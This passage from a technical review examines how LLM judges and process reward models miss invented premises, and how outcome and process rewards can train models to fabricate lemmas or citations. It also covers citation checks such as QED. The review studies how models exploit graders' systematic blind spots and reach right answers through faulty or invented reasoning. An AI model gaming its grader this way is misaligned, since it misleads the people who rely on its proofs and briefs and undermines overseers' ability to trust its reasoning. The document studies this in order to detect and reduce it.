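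A judge can also have a low miss rate because it objects too readily. GPT-5.5 missed only about 16% of each type of error, but it objected too early in 34% of the solutions with knowledge errors and 44% of those with logical errors.

Most of the process reward models had been trained only on mathematics, where a judge can often test a statement by calculation. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on a mathematics test but averaged 37.4 on LSR-Ben, on a scale that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. VersaPRM, which had been trained on more subjects, scored higher in biology, with 44.3 to Qwen's 33.6. Even so, VersaPRM missed about 70% of knowledge errors.

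Almost all the knowledge errors came from science questions and most of the logical errors came from logic problems, so some of the gap between error types may reflect the subject. Sun and colleagues switched off the LLMs' extended reasoning for the main test. Switching it on raised GPT-5.5's average score from 50.1 to 58.9, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 63.8 to 64.4. The researchers did not break those scores down by error type.

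An older test keeps the subject constant. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, took correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o plant a particular kind of error in each. These are the average scores for the kinds that come closest to premise and inference errors, where random guessing scores 50:

| Planted error | 14 process reward models | 4 proprietary LLMs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
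| A statement contradicts an established fact | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| A theorem appears where it doesn't apply | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| A step contradicts another step | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| A necessary condition is missing | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |

The second row resembles ChatGPT's mistake in First Proof, where it applied an "almost every" theorem as if it held for every case. Neither group of judges did consistently worse on false statements than on contradictions between steps. Both did worst when a necessary condition was missing and there was no false sentence to object to.

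Some of the process reward models approved nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B correctly classified 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the faulty ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, and the pattern may apply to them better than the exact scores do.

### Judges that supply a missing premise

An LLM judge can also pass a bad inference by adding the premise it needs. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a set of logic puzzles that state every rule and fact. The puzzle contained a rule that can be shortened to "if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled". The model QwQ-32B concluded "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule.

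The step doesn't follow from the two statements it cites. Prover9, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given formulas, rejected it, but the LLM judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues think the judges favored what was plausible over what the cited premises implied, and supplied the missing support themselves. They give only this one worked case and don't report how often such errors occur.

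Supplying the missing premise did little harm here because the puzzle contained the rule. Outside a puzzle, the missing premise may be false. Suppose the lawyer in the airline case had written only that the passenger sued after 29 months, that a bankruptcy stay covered eight of them, and that the suit was therefore on time. An automated judge might silently add the rule that a stay pauses the time limit for suing. Nobody could look up that rule because it would not appear in the brief.

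People also fill in missing premises, and an evaluator who refused to would reject most ordinary prose. The remedy is to write down the added premise so that someone can check it.

LLM judges also made the reverse mistake of rejecting valid steps. In the same puzzle, one of two things had to be true, and each implied that there was no infection, so there was no infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected this step when it acted as the judge. When the same model only translated the steps into formulas for Prover9 to check, the step passed.

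In a wider comparison, three LLM judges agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps, even though the judges had reference solutions. Translating the steps into formal logic and checking them with Prover9 reached 98% to 99% agreement without reference solutions. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, which makes the comparison less independent. Prover9 also takes the puzzle's rules as given, as a proof assistant does with its axioms, so it improves the inference check but doesn't check whether a premise is true.

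### Polished proofs with a false central claim

For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. They then built an automated grader, ProofGrader, using OpenAI's o3 model. It reads each proof alongside a marking scheme and an official or other human-written solution, and takes the median of five scores. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

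The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five scores were off by two points or more. ProofGrader had given too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but had a false central claim. In one, DeepSeek-R1 asserted that a function f(s, t) was never negative. The whole argument depended on this claim, which simple counterexamples disprove. ProofGrader treated the error as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

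ProofGrader could also be too harsh about a false statement that the final argument didn't depend on. DeepSeek-R1 began another proof with incorrect equations, then started again and gave a valid argument. The experts graded only the final argument, but ProofGrader took points off for the abandoned equations. Overall, it scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

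In both proofs, the grader misjudged how much of the argument depended on the false statement. Similarly, LLM reviewers of scientific papers have flagged integrity concerns and still recommended acceptance.

o3 overrated polished but flawed proofs more when it had no solution or marking scheme to consult. Without this material, it scored the weakest proofs, which experts had given 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high. It gave one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem full marks and called it "essentially correct". With the material, o3 identified an inequality in the proof that fails for some values and gave it 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved proofs with sophisticated presentation but fundamental errors.

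A judge may also share the writer's false beliefs. The researchers compared graders built from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and each was least accurate on proofs by its own model family. On average, the Gemini grader scored Gemini's proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's 0.09 points too low. But the o3 grader scored its own family's proofs slightly too low, so shared beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

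### What stricter instructions change

Ma and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt that told the grader to follow the marking scheme literally and penalize any deviation. The normal prompt let the grader give equal credit for other valid approaches.

| Grader | Average bias, normal → strict | Average error, normal → strict | Agreement with experts' ranking, normal → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
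| o3 | −0.01 → −0.30 | 0.96 → 1.10 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 → +0.32 | 1.34 → 1.23 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 → +0.40 | 1.37 → 1.27 | 0.48 → 0.44 |

Strictness lowered the scores all three graders gave. This helped Gemini and o4-mini, whose scores had been too high, but made o3 less accurate because its scores had been about right. None of the graders got better at ranking the proofs of a problem from worst to best, as they should have if strictness had helped them find false claims. They seem to have graded good and bad proofs alike more harshly.

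On the damaged programming problems, an explicit instruction to look for faulty premises helped every model. The strict grading prompt concerned only the marking scheme, so it was an instruction to be severe, with no direction to check the premises.

### Errors that expert referees found

Research proofs usually have no official solution to compare with. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to make them easier to judge by first having a model rewrite them as short blocks in ordinary language. Each block gives its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct, and another step combines the objections into a verdict.

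One example comes from a proof about a set S of numbers. An early step shows that S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the rewritten block puts them next to each other, and the model detected the mismatch.

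The method can expose this kind of false premise because the text contains what the proof established, but it can't do the same for a theorem from another paper. So for their test on First Proof's second batch, Barkallah and colleagues also told the model to search the web for cited definitions, check that the proof used every cited result correctly, and look for counterexamples. They blocked GitHub and First Proof's website so that the model couldn't find the referees' reports.

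The test used 16 solutions on which the referees had agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. The flawed ones contained 24 errors that the referees had identified. To get credit, a judge had to explain what was wrong, not just point to the right place. Both methods used GPT-5.5:

| Method | Share of the referees' errors found | Share of objections that matched one |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reading the original proof | 54% | 76% |
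| Rewriting the proof and checking each block | 66% | 77% |

Repeating the block checks and pooling their objections raised the share of errors found to 71%. Rerunning the ordinary judge barely increased the share it found, which suggests that it kept missing the same errors.

The gap between 54% and 66% is only about three of the 24 errors, so it could easily be chance. The method also did better than an ordinary judge on a larger set of 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. That test used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, which still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight attempts with either method.

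Barkallah and colleagues don't separate false premises from bad inferences in these results. The First Proof errors include both a wrong definition and a claim made without argument, so the 66% isn't a detection rate for invented theorems. The results also exclude solutions on which the referees disagreed, which may be harder to judge.

### Premises, inferences and access to sources

Process reward models are worse at judging premises than inferences, at least outside mathematics. LLM judges are weak at both, and which they judge worse depends largely on what they can check a premise against. The programs tested in REVEAL had the relevant passages and were better at checking facts than logic. In LSR-Ben, where judges could rely only on their training, the LLMs among them were about equally bad at judging premises and inferences.

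LSR-Ben probably overstates how well LLM judges catch invented premises. Its science questions come from a widely used academic test, so a judge has often learned the correct fact in training and can notice a false one. But a judge has learned no fact that contradicts *Varghese*, an invented court decision. It may not recognize the case, but it can't conclude from that alone that the case is fake, because it won't recognize many real decisions either.

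It is still unclear how much web search helps with such cases, because none of these experiments ran the same judge with and without it. In the First Proof test, GPT-5.5 could search the web, but even with the block method, a single run missed about a third of the errors the referees had found.

Ma and colleagues' graders offer an indirect comparison, since they tried each model with different materials:

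| Material given to the grader | o3's average error | DeepSeek-R1's average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme only | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The reference solution alone, which contained a correct proof of the same problem, helped o3 somewhat but barely helped DeepSeek-R1. The marking scheme, which listed the steps that earned credit, helped both models much more. Search is more like the reference solution than the marking scheme, because it can find the right paper but the judge still has to identify which sentence of the argument to compare with it.

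## What process and outcome supervision reward

An automated judge that misses an invented premise accepts one bad argument. If developers also use that judge to train a model, the judge's mistakes affect the model's later arguments. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds that score well more common. The score can depend on the final answer (outcome supervision) or on the steps (process supervision). Both methods can reward an argument that rests on an invented premise.

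### The two rewards as formulas

Outcome supervision compares the final answer with an answer key:

R(outcome) = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

Process supervision gives each step a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores. With s₁ to sₙ for the scores of n steps, two common rules are:

R(process) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

R(process) = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest step score, which worked better in its tests than the average or the last step's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines process reward as a sum.

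The rule for combining scores matters when one premise looks doubtful. Suppose a scorer gives *Varghese* 0.3 and the other three statements in the airline argument 0.99 each. The product is 0.29 and the smallest score is 0.30, but the average is 0.82 because the three high scores offset the low one. Now suppose *Varghese* looks plausible and gets 0.95. The product rises to 0.92, and no rule for combining the scores will reveal the bad premise.

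### What each reward pays for

For simplicity, every score in this table is 0 or 1. The last two columns compare a scorer that catches every error with one that catches only bad inferences.

| Premises | Inferences | Final answer | Outcome reward | Process reward, perfect scorer | Process reward, inference check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Good | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | Bad | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
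| True | Bad | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Good | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False | Good | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| False | Bad | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Bad | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

True premises and good inferences can't lead to a wrong answer, so the table has no row for that combination.

Outcome supervision rewards a flawed argument whenever its final answer is correct. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a physics question about a picture of magnets. The model's response described one pair as attracting, north pole to south, when the picture showed two south poles repelling. The response still gave the correct option, so a grader with an answer key would have given it full marks.

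A scorer that checks only inferences rewards a valid argument from a false premise, even when the answer is wrong.

### The first comparisons used mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math word problems. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, which is outcome supervision. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers count that as process supervision because it teaches every step.

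Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the answer or a reward model decided which one to submit. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 right-answer solutions from each model:

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
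| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of right answers, but the outcome-trained model reached more of them through wrong reasoning. The last column is noisy. The 19.8% drops to 7.9% if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

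Although the outcome-trained reward model had learned only from whether final answers were right, its step scores unexpectedly agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a good step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps may be more likely to lead to a rewarded result.

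Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and models built from GPT-4. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model on those labels. They used its scores to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. The solutions it picked had a wrong final answer 21.8% of the time. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, its error rate was 27.1%, compared with 36.2% for an outcome-trained reward model.

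This study did not measure reasoning errors in the chosen solutions, because the researchers graded those solutions by their final answers. They deliberately gave labelers convincing solutions with wrong answers, which must contain at least one mistake. Only 14% of the labeled solutions reached the right answer, so the reward model was trained on few examples of a false step leading to a right answer.

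Neither study tested premises much, because a mathematics problem supplies most of the premises. In one of Uesato and colleagues' problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", an invented premise that any annotator can see is false, and multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12.

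Competition problems also rely on outside facts, such as trigonometric identities, but a labeler can look these up in a textbook or test them with a few numbers. The problems contain nothing like *Varghese*, which a labeler could check only by searching court records.

### What annotators can verify

Definitions of a wrong step usually cover false premises. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark the first step that stated incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. An annotator who follows either definition should reject an invented case.

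Annotators can reject only what they can recognize as false. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a reference solution to each problem, and Lightman and colleagues' labelers had the correct final answer. Both help with checking arithmetic, but neither would help with an unfamiliar precedent. Automated scorers often have even less reference material. *PRISM* (2026) instructs a model to judge each step's logic, mathematics and consistency with the problem, which it can do without consulting a source.

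Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a stricter definition, under which a step is valid only if a program can derive it from the starting facts and the earlier steps. To make training examples, they plant one bad step in a correct argument and recompute the later steps so that they follow from it. The result is close in structure to a valid argument with an invented premise.

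That definition works for logic puzzles, which state all the facts. In a legal argument, it would rule out real precedents as well as invented ones, because neither kind follows from the facts of the case.

### How training can favor invention

Suppose a model is writing a proof and can't justify one step. It can cover the gap with a bad inference or an invented lemma. If the grader catches 90% of bad inferences but only 20% of invented lemmas, a proof with a bad inference passes 10% of the time and one with an invented lemma passes 80% of the time.

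Suppose also that the model starts by using each method half the time, and that its developers train it only on the proofs that pass. After one round, inventions outnumber bad inferences by eight to one. If the model's next proofs have the same mix, the ratio after a second round is 64 to one. With P for the share of invented premises the grader catches and I for the share of bad inferences:

new ratio of inventions to bad inferences = old ratio × (1 − P) / (1 − I)

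The table compares this grader with two whose detection rates are equal:

| | Catches 90% of bad inferences, 20% of inventions | Catches 90% of both | Catches 20% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions among flawed proofs at the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Flawed proofs that pass at the start | 45% | 10% | 80% |
| After two rounds | 79% | 10% | 80% |

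Equal detection rates remove the preference for invention, even if both rates are low. With unequal rates, the grader also becomes less reliable as training goes on. It passes 45% of flawed proofs at first and 79% after two rounds, although the grader hasn't changed. Testing it before training would therefore make it look much more reliable than it is later.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a model can learn to exploit a grader's systematic errors but not its random ones. A grader that passed a random 45% of flawed proofs would make as many mistakes at the start, but the model would gain nothing by switching from one kind of flaw to the other.

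The real difference may be much smaller than in this example. In the tests on science questions and logic problems, process reward models missed 67.2% of false premises and 50.5% of logical errors. If every miss let a solution pass, the ratio would grow by a factor of about 1.33 per round, which is still a factor of about 17 after ten rounds.

Equal detection rates don't make the model honest. If admitting a gap in a proof earns no reward, inventing a lemma to fill it has a higher expected reward, even if the lemma passes only 10% of the time. Penalizing rejected proofs can change this, but the penalty must be large when detection is poor. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of L for rejection, an invented lemma that passes 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2L, so L must exceed 4 to make admitting the gap the better choice. If the grader caught 90% of inventions,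 any penalty above 1/9 would be enough.

Inventing a lemma can also be rewarded more often than trying to find a real proof. Suppose the model would find a proof half the time and otherwise end with a bad inference, which passes 10% of the time. It would pass 55% of the time (50% plus half of 10%), compared with 80% if it invented the lemma right away.

Under outcome reward, the detection rates don't matter. A solution with an invented lemma gets full reward if its final answer is right and none if it is wrong. Training therefore discourages inventions that make the answer wrong but keeps the harmless-looking ones, such as the theorem that ChatGPT misstated in First Proof while reaching a right answer.

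### How often right answers come from wrong reasoning

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to check solutions to mathematics problems that had reached the right answer. It found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of those written by three models. The researchers then trained another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at around 30%.

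The same thing happened with questions about images. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome-only training raised the share of answers that were right, but not the share that were both right and supported by their reasoning.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people study such solutions from a small outcome-trained model. The annotators sorted the flaws into six types:

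| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Using an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be 0 | 34 |
| Reaching the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Claiming a general rule after testing a few cases | 21 |
| Jumping to the right result without a derivation (a "miracle step") | 21 |
| Making an unproved assumption that happens to fit | 18 |
| Making an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

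The unproved assumptions are closest to invented premises. In one example, the model assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The task is to find the largest possible area, which an equilateral triangle happens to have, so the answer is right.

Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps often come from memory. They asked the model for answers without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely replies. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. A model that already has the answer can attach almost any argument to it and still earn the outcome reward.

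Larger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. The researchers tested them on 32 problems that their small model had solved only by faulty reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning for 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet for 11 of 26 and o4-mini for 12 of 25. Because of how the problems were chosen, these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems. Newer models have since replaced all four.

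Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward that compared its reasoning with a marking scheme for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 (71%), but unproved assumptions fell only from 213 to 167 (22%). This is what the selection example predicts if the grader was worse at catching assumptions. The study didn't measure how often the grader caught each flaw, so assumptions may instead have been harder to train away.

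Ding and colleagues used a milder penalty. A right answer with sound reasoning earned 1, a right answer with faulty reasoning 0, and a wrong answer −1. Training compares each solution with the average for the same problem. At first most solutions are wrong, so the average is below 0 and training reinforces even right answers with faulty reasoning. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above 0 and training starts to discourage right answers with faulty reasoning. This method reduced the share of faulty reasoning and improved accuracy, but it relied on a second model to find the faults. A right answer based on invented premises would still earn 1 if that model missed them.

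### Step scores that come from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them from final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd does this. A model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's score is the share of them that reach the correct answer.

Suppose a solution states an invented lemma and six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, so the lemma scores 0.75. A true lemma that is hard for the model to use might lead to the correct answer only twice and score 0.25. The scores measure how often a step leads to the correct answer, not whether the step is true, although training on them looks like process supervision because every step has its own score.

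Jia and colleagues make the same criticism and propose a different method. Their reward model estimates how likely each step is to be wrong, and the step most likely to be wrong has the most influence on the score for the whole solution. But they still train it on final answers and treat a right answer as a sign that no step was wrong, so a solution with a false premise and a right answer counts as a good example.

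In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allow for errors that a model later corrects. Their reward model estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid argument (b) and the chance that it repairs a broken one (r). If v is the probability that the argument was valid before the step, then afterward:

new v = v × (1 − b) + (1 − v) × r

Suppose citing *Varghese* reduces v to 0.2. If the model then replaces *Varghese* with a real case, and that step has b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the new v is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. Most other methods treat everything after the first error as wrong, so a model gets no credit for withdrawing an invented premise. Gan and colleagues train on some human step labels along with many final answers, so the scores don't depend on final answers alone.

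Step labels can also come from a proof assistant. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs, then trains a reward model that reads ordinary mathematical prose. This method needs no answer key or human labels, but it works only for arguments that someone can translate into Lean.

### Step scores in law and other subjects

Zeng and colleagues built VersaPRM to score reasoning steps in 14 subjects, including law, biology and philosophy. The language model Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 84,000 solutions to multiple-choice questions, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B labeled the first bad step in each. On law questions, using VersaPRM's scores to weight a vote among several solutions gave 7.9% higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. The gain was 1.3% when the scores came from a reward model trained on mathematics.

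This shows that step scores can help choose the right option in a legal question, but Zeng and colleagues measured only the final answers, not whether the chosen solutions cited real law.

Their labeling instructions have an unusual rule about premises. A good step must be easy to verify from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, and labelers should mark a step bad if checking it would take an obscure reference. This rule would penalize an invented holding from an obscure case, but also a real one. A model trained on such labels might learn to leave out the citation and present the same claim as common knowledge, which would be harder to check.

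The labeler also depended heavily on its instructions, which included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. The researchers manually checked 30 solutions that it had marked entirely correct and agreed with 83% of its verdicts. When they removed both the answer and the definitions at once, agreement on these solutions fell to 7%. The result doesn't show which mattered more, but outside an exam there is often no correct answer to provide.

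### Step scores tied to sources

A scorer can check premises better if it has the relevant source. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a reward model for systems that search for documents. The model judges whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) requires each step in a fact-check to be logically sound and directly supported by the evidence provided, and it penalizes assumptions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Under either rule, a step that relies on an invented study should score badly, because the sources wouldn't contain that study.

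*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to train two small models that could search for evidence before answering medical questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged each step by up to 15 yes-or-no criteria developed with clinicians, including whether the step assessed the retrieved evidence critically and whether it applied that evidence to the patient. The reward combined these judgments with a score for the final answer.

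| Reward | Average accuracy, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer plus one score for the whole reasoning | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer plus a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring the reasoning as a whole barely helped, but scoring each step raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points, probably because it identified which steps to change. The larger model's score for using evidence critically also rose, from 26% before training to 49%. Training rewarded this directly, so some improvement was to be expected, and the model still failed to meet about half of the criteria in that group.

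The judge in FaithMed received only the evidence the model had just retrieved, so rewards of this kind do more to discourage fabricated and misgrounded citations than false premises from a bad source.

Developers can also reward a model for challenging someone else's premise. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about images, including questions that described the image falsely. The model earned reward for judging the premise correctly, and another model scored its reasoning for coherence, relevance and support for the answer. The trained model's score on the main measure of false-premise detection rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Such premises are easier to check than a citation because an image contains the evidence needed to test many claims about it.

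### Choosing between steps and answers

The best reason to use process supervision is that it can locate a false premise. If a ten-step argument reaches a wrong answer, outcome reward gives all ten steps the same low score, and it takes many attempts to isolate the faulty step. Scoring each step can directly identify a false premise, such as an invented case, even when the final answer is right.

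The main argument against process supervision is that it needs a judge for the steps, and the model can learn to fool that judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back a weakness that developers had removed by checking final answers automatically. A plausible citation doesn't change whether a final answer matches the answer key. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model trained only on step rewards often wrote steps that seemed plausible one at a time but contradicted each other.

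Outcome supervision has the advantage of relying on something outside the argument. If an invented premise leads to a wrong answer, the model loses the reward however convincing the premise sounds, and nobody has to check the premise. The benefit is smaller for multiple-choice questions. *Gazal-R1* (2025) notes that a medical model can choose the correct letter after a completely illogical or factually wrong chain of reasoning. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

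Much of law and science has no answer key. Nobody can look up whether the passenger sued the airline in time. A court can rule on it, but the ruling may depend on whether the judge believes the brief. A model rewarded for winning motions would be learning from the judge's approval, which the invented authorities in *Lacey* nearly won. An experiment can test a scientific prediction, but it may take months, and a correct prediction doesn't show that the studies cited for it exist.

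Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Outcome feedback is therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, where false premises are usually easier to expose. Under this recommendation, evaluators would rely on process feedback in the fields where invented premises are hardest to check.

Where an answer key does exist, developers can use both. Posterior GRPO, a training method for programming, adds a reward for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. In the selection example, a rule like this would give no reward for an invented lemma that led to a wrong answer, but one that left the answer right would still earn the extra reward 80% of the time.

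## Checks aimed at premises and what they miss

A grader that rarely catches invented premises can train a model to produce more of them. One remedy is to look up every cited source in a separate step before anyone follows the reasoning.

### Five tests for a cited theorem

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system of AI agents that write and check proofs for research problems. When the researchers used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 without a dedicated citation check, a high percentage of the citations were faulty. Some links didn't exist, and some sources didn't contain the cited theorem.

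QED therefore requires the agent writing a proof to give the exact statement and location of every theorem it cites, and to show that the theorem's conditions hold. A second agent sees the problem and the finished proof but not the first agent's reasoning. It applies five tests to each citation:

| Test | An error it should catch |
|---|---|
| The link works | An invented web address |
| The title and authors match | A working link to a different paper, as in four of the fake NeurIPS references |
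| The statement is at the stated place | ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem" in First Proof, which the cited paper doesn't contain |
| The wording matches | ChatGPT's change of "almost every" to "every" in a theorem about a heat equation |
| The proof meets the theorem's conditions | In First Proof, Momus's use of a theorem about paper Möbius bands for maps that don't preserve lengths |

A program can do the first test in a second, but the last one takes mathematical understanding.

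QED runs these tests along with other preliminary checks, such as a word-by-word comparison of what the proof proves with the original problem. It checks each step only if the proof passes. An and colleagues found that an agent told to check everything at once spread its attention too thin and missed critical errors. Checking in this order also prevents a persuasive derivation from making up for a bad citation. Human referees, by contrast, tend to study the difficult steps and often take published theorems on trust.

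### Seventeen accepted proofs

Experts in several fields gave An and colleagues 18 research projects, and QED solved five of them for roughly $50 to $1,000 each. Across all 18, a verifier using GPT-5.5 examined 214 attempted proofs and passed 17, all of which the experts accepted.

That is a good result from a small sample. Even if 16% of the proofs that such a verifier passes were flawed, 17 in a row would all be good about 5% of the time. The 17 may also have much in common, because 12 of the 16 runs listed for the successful projects come from one project on fluid equations.

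An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. That number matters because a verifier that rejected everything would never pass a flawed proof either. A strict verifier does little harm in mathematics, where the system can try again, but a checker that rejected real precedents in court would deprive someone of a good argument.

The researchers also retested QED on two probability problems it had solved, removing one part of the system at a time. Without the required citation format, the system misstated a theorem in some attempts, so the theorem no longer applied. Without the citation check, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes.

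The theorem in the notes wasn't invented, so this experiment is better evidence that the check enforces a standard for sources than that it stops fabrication. An and colleagues describe the experiments as diagnostic and give no error rates, because testing more versions would have taken too much of the experts' time.

A false theorem quoted accurately from a published paper would pass all five tests. For 40 years, anyone who quoted the false closure claim from Walter's 1986 proof word for word would have had a flawless citation. A model can also avoid the tests by citing nothing. In First Proof, ProofCouncil called some results from recent papers "standard". QED has to catch such claims in its step-by-step check.

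### Harnesses that checked their citations and still failed

The three harnesses in First Proof's second batch also tried to check their citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still saw many failures. Of the harnesses' 29 solutions, 15 had problems with references. In nine of those, the only problem was missing citations, which no check of the citations already in a proof can detect.

The other six had an incorrect citation. They include the UCLA harness's proof, which was built on a false lemma, and ProofCouncil's solution, which depended on an unpublished claim about matroids. QED's third test should catch both, because the cited papers apparently don't contain the statements.

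This doesn't show that QED's check is better, because First Proof graded everything the harnesses returned within 24 hours, including attempts that had plainly failed, while the 17 out of 17 figure covers only proofs that QED's verifier had passed. A fair comparison would run both kinds of check on the same proofs.

In First Proof's October test, ProofCouncil, a harness that mainly uses GPT-6 Astra, had more solutions with adequate citations than GPT-6 Astra itself, so a harness can improve on its model's citations. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that both the problems and the scoring had changed since May, so the October results don't measure progress over that period.

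### Checking a few citations at random

A judge or referee with little time may check only a few citations. The original brief in *Lacey* had 27, of which about nine were wrong. The chance that three random checks miss all nine is:

18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25 = 28%

At least two of the cases did not exist. If exactly two were fake, the chance of missing both is much higher:

| Citations checked | Miss all nine wrong citations | Miss both nonexistent cases | Miss a single bad citation |
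|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 79% | 89% |
| 5 | 11% | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 39% | 63% |

The first column assumes that the checker opens each decision and compares it with the brief. Searching only for the case names is the quickest check, but it is the least likely to find an error because it can detect only the two nonexistent cases. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those two, the checker would have to look up 19 of the 27.

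Random citation checks are good at exposing a brief that is careless throughout but poor at finding a single invented premise. They are also as likely to pick a citation for a passing remark as the citation for the main rule. The special master in *Lacey* did better by looking up authorities that had nearly persuaded him.

The advantage of a random check is that the writer can't predict it. If a lawyer files ten briefs, each with 27 citations, two of which are fake, checking three random citations per brief has a 91% chance of exposing at least one fake across the ten briefs.

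The same applies to training, where a grader that checks three of 27 citations at random has a 21% chance of finding at least one of two invented ones. If each flawed solution that gets through earns a reward of 1, a penalty of about 3.7 for each one caught reduces the expected gain to zero.

### Programs that look up every reference

A program can look up all the references. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that first searches Crossref, a database of over 140 million scholarly works, and compares the closest records with the reference. If the match is poor or something looks wrong, the tool searches two more databases and compares the lists of authors. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it calculates:

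confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

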